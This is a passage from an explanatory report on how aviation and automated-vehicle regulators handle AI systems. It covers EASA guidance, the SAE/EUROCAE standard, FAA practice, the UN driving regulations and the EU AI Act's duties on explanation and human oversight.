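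The different treatment is partly justified. Many of EASA's objectives concern the quality of a dataset that people have collected and labelled, but the Tartu policy produced its own data by driving in a simulator. A reviewer who checked only those data would miss the gaps in its reward function.

None of this governed the flights in which Centaur controlled a Gripen, because EASA's rules are for civil aircraft.

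### Reinforcement learning and absent supervisors

On 3 June, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of the paper that would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning and Level 3. In the operations it considers, EASA expects the human user to be at a distance or not involved at all.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's blog summary of the opening chapters, describes two forms of oversight for such systems. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate technical system does the job of a human monitor. EASA intends both forms to meet the European Union's legal requirement for effective human oversight.

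Oversight delegated to a technical system resembles the shields that check a car's proposed actions, and like them it may miss whatever the sensors miss. Such a system does not need readable explanations on a screen, so explanations are then mainly for developers, certifiers and investigators.

The same summary describes a proposal that could make it easier to use learned systems in more dangerous functions. If a system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA might lower its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. An EASA board would decide. This would partly answer the complaint that demanding rules can keep out a system that saves lives. But a company would need good evidence of the benefit before the system enters normal service. The proposal suggests gathering some of it in "shadow operations", where a system runs on real data.

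Comments closed on 12 August 2026, and EASA's download page still labelled the document "Proposed Issue 3" in December.

EASA has also begun to write formal rules, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the notice as the first of two stages, covering assistance to people and teamwork between people and AI. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the framework addresses explainability, robustness and the reduction of safety risks. A second notice will connect these general specifications to the existing rules for particular parts of aviation. Until EASA completes that work, companies have to settle many details project by project.

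EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities sets a broad goal for explainability, which is that users, companies and authorities should get the information they need to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs. A statement that a model's training data included no snow would therefore count, even though it explains no particular decision. EASA's list of questions for authorities to ask follows the distinction between explaining a system and showing that it is safe. Explanations come under the human's role, along with alerts and training, while AI assurance covers whether the model performs well enough.

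### The joint industry standard and the American approach

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems. Companies would use it voluntarily, but an agreed method could spare them from negotiating the same points with an authority on every project.

In August 2025, the committee's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) described a draft of the first issue that covers only supervised models that do not change after training, in components no more critical than level C. Failures at that level might greatly increase a crew's workload but should not cause a catastrophe. Developers cannot use the standard if the safety analysis calls for level A or B. It also excludes human factors, so it is unlikely to contain rules on what a pilot should be told.

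The committee treats safety in machine learning largely as a matter of how often the model is right and which errors the wider system can tolerate. Once deployed, the model counts as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or neither. This approach works well for a component with a measurable target, such as a detector that must find a runway in 99 per cent of images, but it is harder to apply to a policy whose success depends on other agents.

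At the time of the first ballot, which drew about 1,800 comments, the committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due on 30 June 2027.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects instead of general guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests efficient cruising altitudes. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, and Collins chose a function at level D, where failures have minor effects. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its intended conditions of use, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed in writing on how this evidence could satisfy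 the existing rules.

The evidence described there covers how Collins built and tested the network and includes no explanations of individual outputs. The FAA's AI roadmap does require applicants to show that AI decisions are traceable to requirements and that people can understand *or* oversee them. Under that wording, good oversight could make up for a lack of understanding, much as additional safety measures can under EASA's guidance.

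### The two United Nations texts on automated driving

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two texts on automated driving with closely matched technical requirements. There are two because the forum works under two treaties, which give the texts different legal force.

UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose parties include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It will bind the parties that apply it, and they will recognise one another's approvals, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. A party can also accept the regulation but choose not to apply it from that date.

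The global technical regulation, now numbered 26, falls under a 1998 treaty whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. The forum established it on 24 June with twelve votes in favour, including those of all three countries, and three abstentions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The regulation is a template, and each party is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text into national law, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. A country that finds it cannot do so notifies the forum in writing and gives the reason.

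Both texts apply to systems that do all the driving within an operational design domain, including those that may ask a person to take over. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, which must run an audited safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. It must also submit a safety case, show that its simulators and other test environments are credible, and then monitor its vehicles on the road.

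The credibility requirement would be useful for policies like the one from Tartu, which had trouble with tight turns when its developers moved it to a second simulator. A manufacturer with such a policy would have to say which real situations its simulator represents well and where the results become unreliable. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or extra tests.

The safety case has to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, rather than that it meets fixed pass marks, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an analysis from the law firm Covington. Ordinary crash statistics reflect the average driver, which is a less demanding standard, so manufacturers will need other evidence, such as tests against a model of how a good driver would react.

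A proposal for the accompanying guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, asks manufacturers to explain how they define and apply the careful-driver standard, and does not assume any one method is best. This flexibility is understandable because systems and countries differ, but two companies could both claim to match a careful driver while defining one quite differently.

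### Records, reports and the missing duty to explain

The January draft of the global regulation requires a data storage system that records safety-related information about automated driving. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, reports that the data must be protected against tampering and retrievable through an electronic interface. The data must also come in standard formats, with information from the manufacturer on how to interpret them.

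That last item is close to an explanation, but it may explain only what the recorded data mean. Suppose car A's log contains "object 14: class 3, priority 0". The manufacturer's key might show that object 14 was a car and that the software gave it no priority. An investigator would then know what the system concluded, but not why. The data from the Uber crash in Tempe had the same limit.

Manufacturers must also investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. The European Commission has studied which warning signs they could monitor before anyone is hurt. A paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, tested simple measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision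 scored 0.832. Such measures can show that a fleet follows too closely, but they provide no information about the network. They would also give little warning of a car that crosses a junction at the wrong moment.

Covington, Sidley and NHTSA list no duty to explain individual driving decisions in their accounts of the UN texts. Some provisions do require information for the person in the car, such as the January draft's requirement for immediate feedback on whether an attempt to switch on the system has succeeded. In September, Canada and several European countries proposed that if the system abandons an attempt to hand control back, it must promptly tell the person that it has done so and why. "You were not looking at the road" would be a useful explanation because the person can act on it.

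The debate about end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to deciding how to drive, may lead to a broader duty. In October 2026, Japan said that visibility into these systems' decisions is limited, and that it is hard to reproduce their behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. It suggested that the UN working group first identify the issues, then consider whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules.

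Special requirements for end-to-end systems could conflict with the group's terms of reference, which require its proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral. The group could avoid this by requiring every manufacturer to reproduce a recorded decision and identify the inputs that caused it, whatever the design of its software. A company with hand-written rules could do this by tracing the decision through the code, while one with an end-to-end network would have to keep the exact version of the network and its inputs, and run experiments on them. Either company could fail the test, so the requirement would be neutral in form and still address Japan's concerns.

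The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through manufacturers' internal processes. Companies would have to control how they manage data, develop and check models, and make changes, but their AI products would face no new technical tests. The proposal also aims to avoid requiring a new approval for every model update. This would let companies repair faults quickly, but it would rely heavily on their own checks, which may miss conflicts with other fleets.

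Some existing requirements may also be hard to enforce. According to a British paper from September, parts of Regulation No. 185 have no provision for assessing them, and some assessments are not tied to any requirement. Any future duty to explain would have the same defect unless the rules also specified how an authority should check compliance.

### National rules and voluntary standards

The EU already has binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles. A regulation that the European Commission (2022) adopted on 5 August 2022 requires manufacturers to supply safety documentation and run a safety management system. Under the EU's approval system, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. Covington expects the EU to bring the UN regulation into this system soon after its adoption.

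In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Covington noted in May that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not copy the UN text into its regulations, partly because American law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. A safety case depends heavily on its assessors' judgement. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would clarify NHTSA's powers and aims to replace the states' differing rules with a federal framework.

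NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least 31 July 2027. The guidance's 15 possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance, data recording and interactions with emergency services. None is listed as being about explanation, although several could cover it.

China's representative told the UN working party in January that the country is preparing national rules based on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

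Companies can also follow voluntary standards, which become binding only if a law or contract requires them. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists many topics the case should address, but it sets no maximum crash rate. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It supplements older standards on electronic faults and on functions that are dangerous even when they work as designed. It guides developers in setting safety requirements for an AI component, managing its data and arguing that the component is safe enough. Under either document, developers can include explanations as part of their evidence for safety.

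### How the EU's AI Act reaches aircraft and cars

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and contains some of the clearest legal duties on explanation. Three articles matter most:

- **Article 13** requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions have to describe the system's limits and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps to explain its output.
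- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. Depending on the circumstances, they must be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system.
- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision with serious effects on them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

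Most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to aircraft or cars, because the Act leaves them to the EU's aviation and vehicle laws. Article 108 amends the basic aviation regulation so that future rules on AI safety components must take account of the Act's technical requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14. Articles 107 and 109 do the same for vehicles. EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to Article 108.

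The phrase "take account of" leaves regulators room to adapt. Article 14 suits a bank employee reviewing a recommendation on a screen, but nobody could review every action of a car. With delegated oversight, EASA tries to achieve the article's purpose by other means.

Article 86 does not carry over in this way, because it is not one of the technical requirements. It also covers only listed systems, which include AI used for credit and recruitment but not the controller of a car. A cyclist hit by car A could not use it to demand an explanation of why the car failed to brake, and would have to rely on accident investigators, the courts and whatever data the car had recorded.

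According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Car and aircraft manufacturers will not automatically have to comply with Article 13 or 14 on either date, because that depends on when the EU adopts the rules for each sector.

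### The texts side by side

| Text | Legal force in December 2026 | Who has to act | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA *Concept Paper*, Issue 02 | Guidance that EASA can apply to a project | Companies seeking aviation approval | Explanation, records and evidence of safety |
| EASA Proposed Issue 03 | Proposal | The same companies, including those using reinforcement learning | Explanation and evidence of safety |
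| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Companies using AI in aviation | Explanation and evidence of safety |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft of a voluntary standard | Developers of aviation equipment | Mainly evidence of safety |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not in force before late January 2027, then binding where applied | Vehicle manufacturers | Evidence of safety, records and reports |
| Global technical regulation No. 26 | Established, but needs national rules | Governments, then manufacturers | Evidence of safety, records and reports |
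| EU regulation of August 2022 | Binding | Makers of fully automated vehicles | Evidence of safety |
| UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Vehicle developers | Evidence of safety |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Law, but reaches aircraft and vehicles through sector rules | Providers of high-risk systems | Information for users and human oversight |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Law, but does not cover a car's driving decisions | Organisations that use listed systems | Explanation to the person affected |

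### When different companies' systems meet

These texts mostly regulate one system or one manufacturer at a time, but the UN rules address part of the coordination problem by requiring automated cars to obey traffic law. If the law at a junction gives priority to vehicles coming from the right, fleet B's first-come, first-served rule is illegal there, and its company must change it. Both fleets then follow the same convention without either company seeing the other's software.

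Traffic law leaves some situations for drivers to work out. On a narrow street with parked cars, it may not settle which of three robotaxis should reverse, so all three can obey the law and still block one another. The draft global regulation requires manufacturers to describe the other road users and traffic that their system can handle, and authorities audit whether a manufacturer has considered reasonably foreseeable situations. In a city with several robotaxi companies, meetings between their cars are certainly foreseeable, so an authority could ask for tests that include the behaviour of rival fleets. However, the summaries of the rules mention no duty on those rivals to help.

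Reports could also reveal a conflict between fleets. If two companies each report a near-collision at the same junction, the authority will have both accounts, which neither company would have alone. To use them, it would need recordings it can synchronize and staff who look for patterns across manufacturers.

The UN rules require a system that can no longer continue safely to bring the car to a "mitigated risk condition". Canada's proposed examples of this condition include stopping in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space. Experts drafting the guidance agreed to do more work on cases where the chosen stopping place might contribute to a collision. The stoppage in Wuhan suggests that they should also consider what happens when a hundred cars stop in the same kind of place at once. Britain has raised the possibility of new requirements for cars that do not get expected remote support,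 as happened to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut.

Japan has proposed a lamp to show that a vehicle is driving itself. In surveys in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany, about 70 per cent of respondents supported making automated driving visible from outside. The lamp might help a police officer decide how to approach a car, but it would not indicate to other cars which convention the vehicle follows or whether it is about to go.

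The next phase of the UN work covers several of these gaps. Its topics include connectivity, emergency vehicles, people directing traffic and the effects of software updates. The new working group holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' copy of the agenda includes end-to-end systems and interactions with other road users. The group's draft amendments are due by January 2029.

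Aviation relies more on central traffic planning. In U-space airspace, which EU countries designate for drones, operators need authorisation for each flight, and a service provider checks that the planned route does not cross another authorised flight at the same time. EASA lists the U-space regulation among those related to its work on AI. Central planning prevents many encounters between different companies' drones, whatever controllers they use. But if a drone leaves its planned route to avoid a crane, its controller and the nearest drone's may still have to determine which drone gives way.
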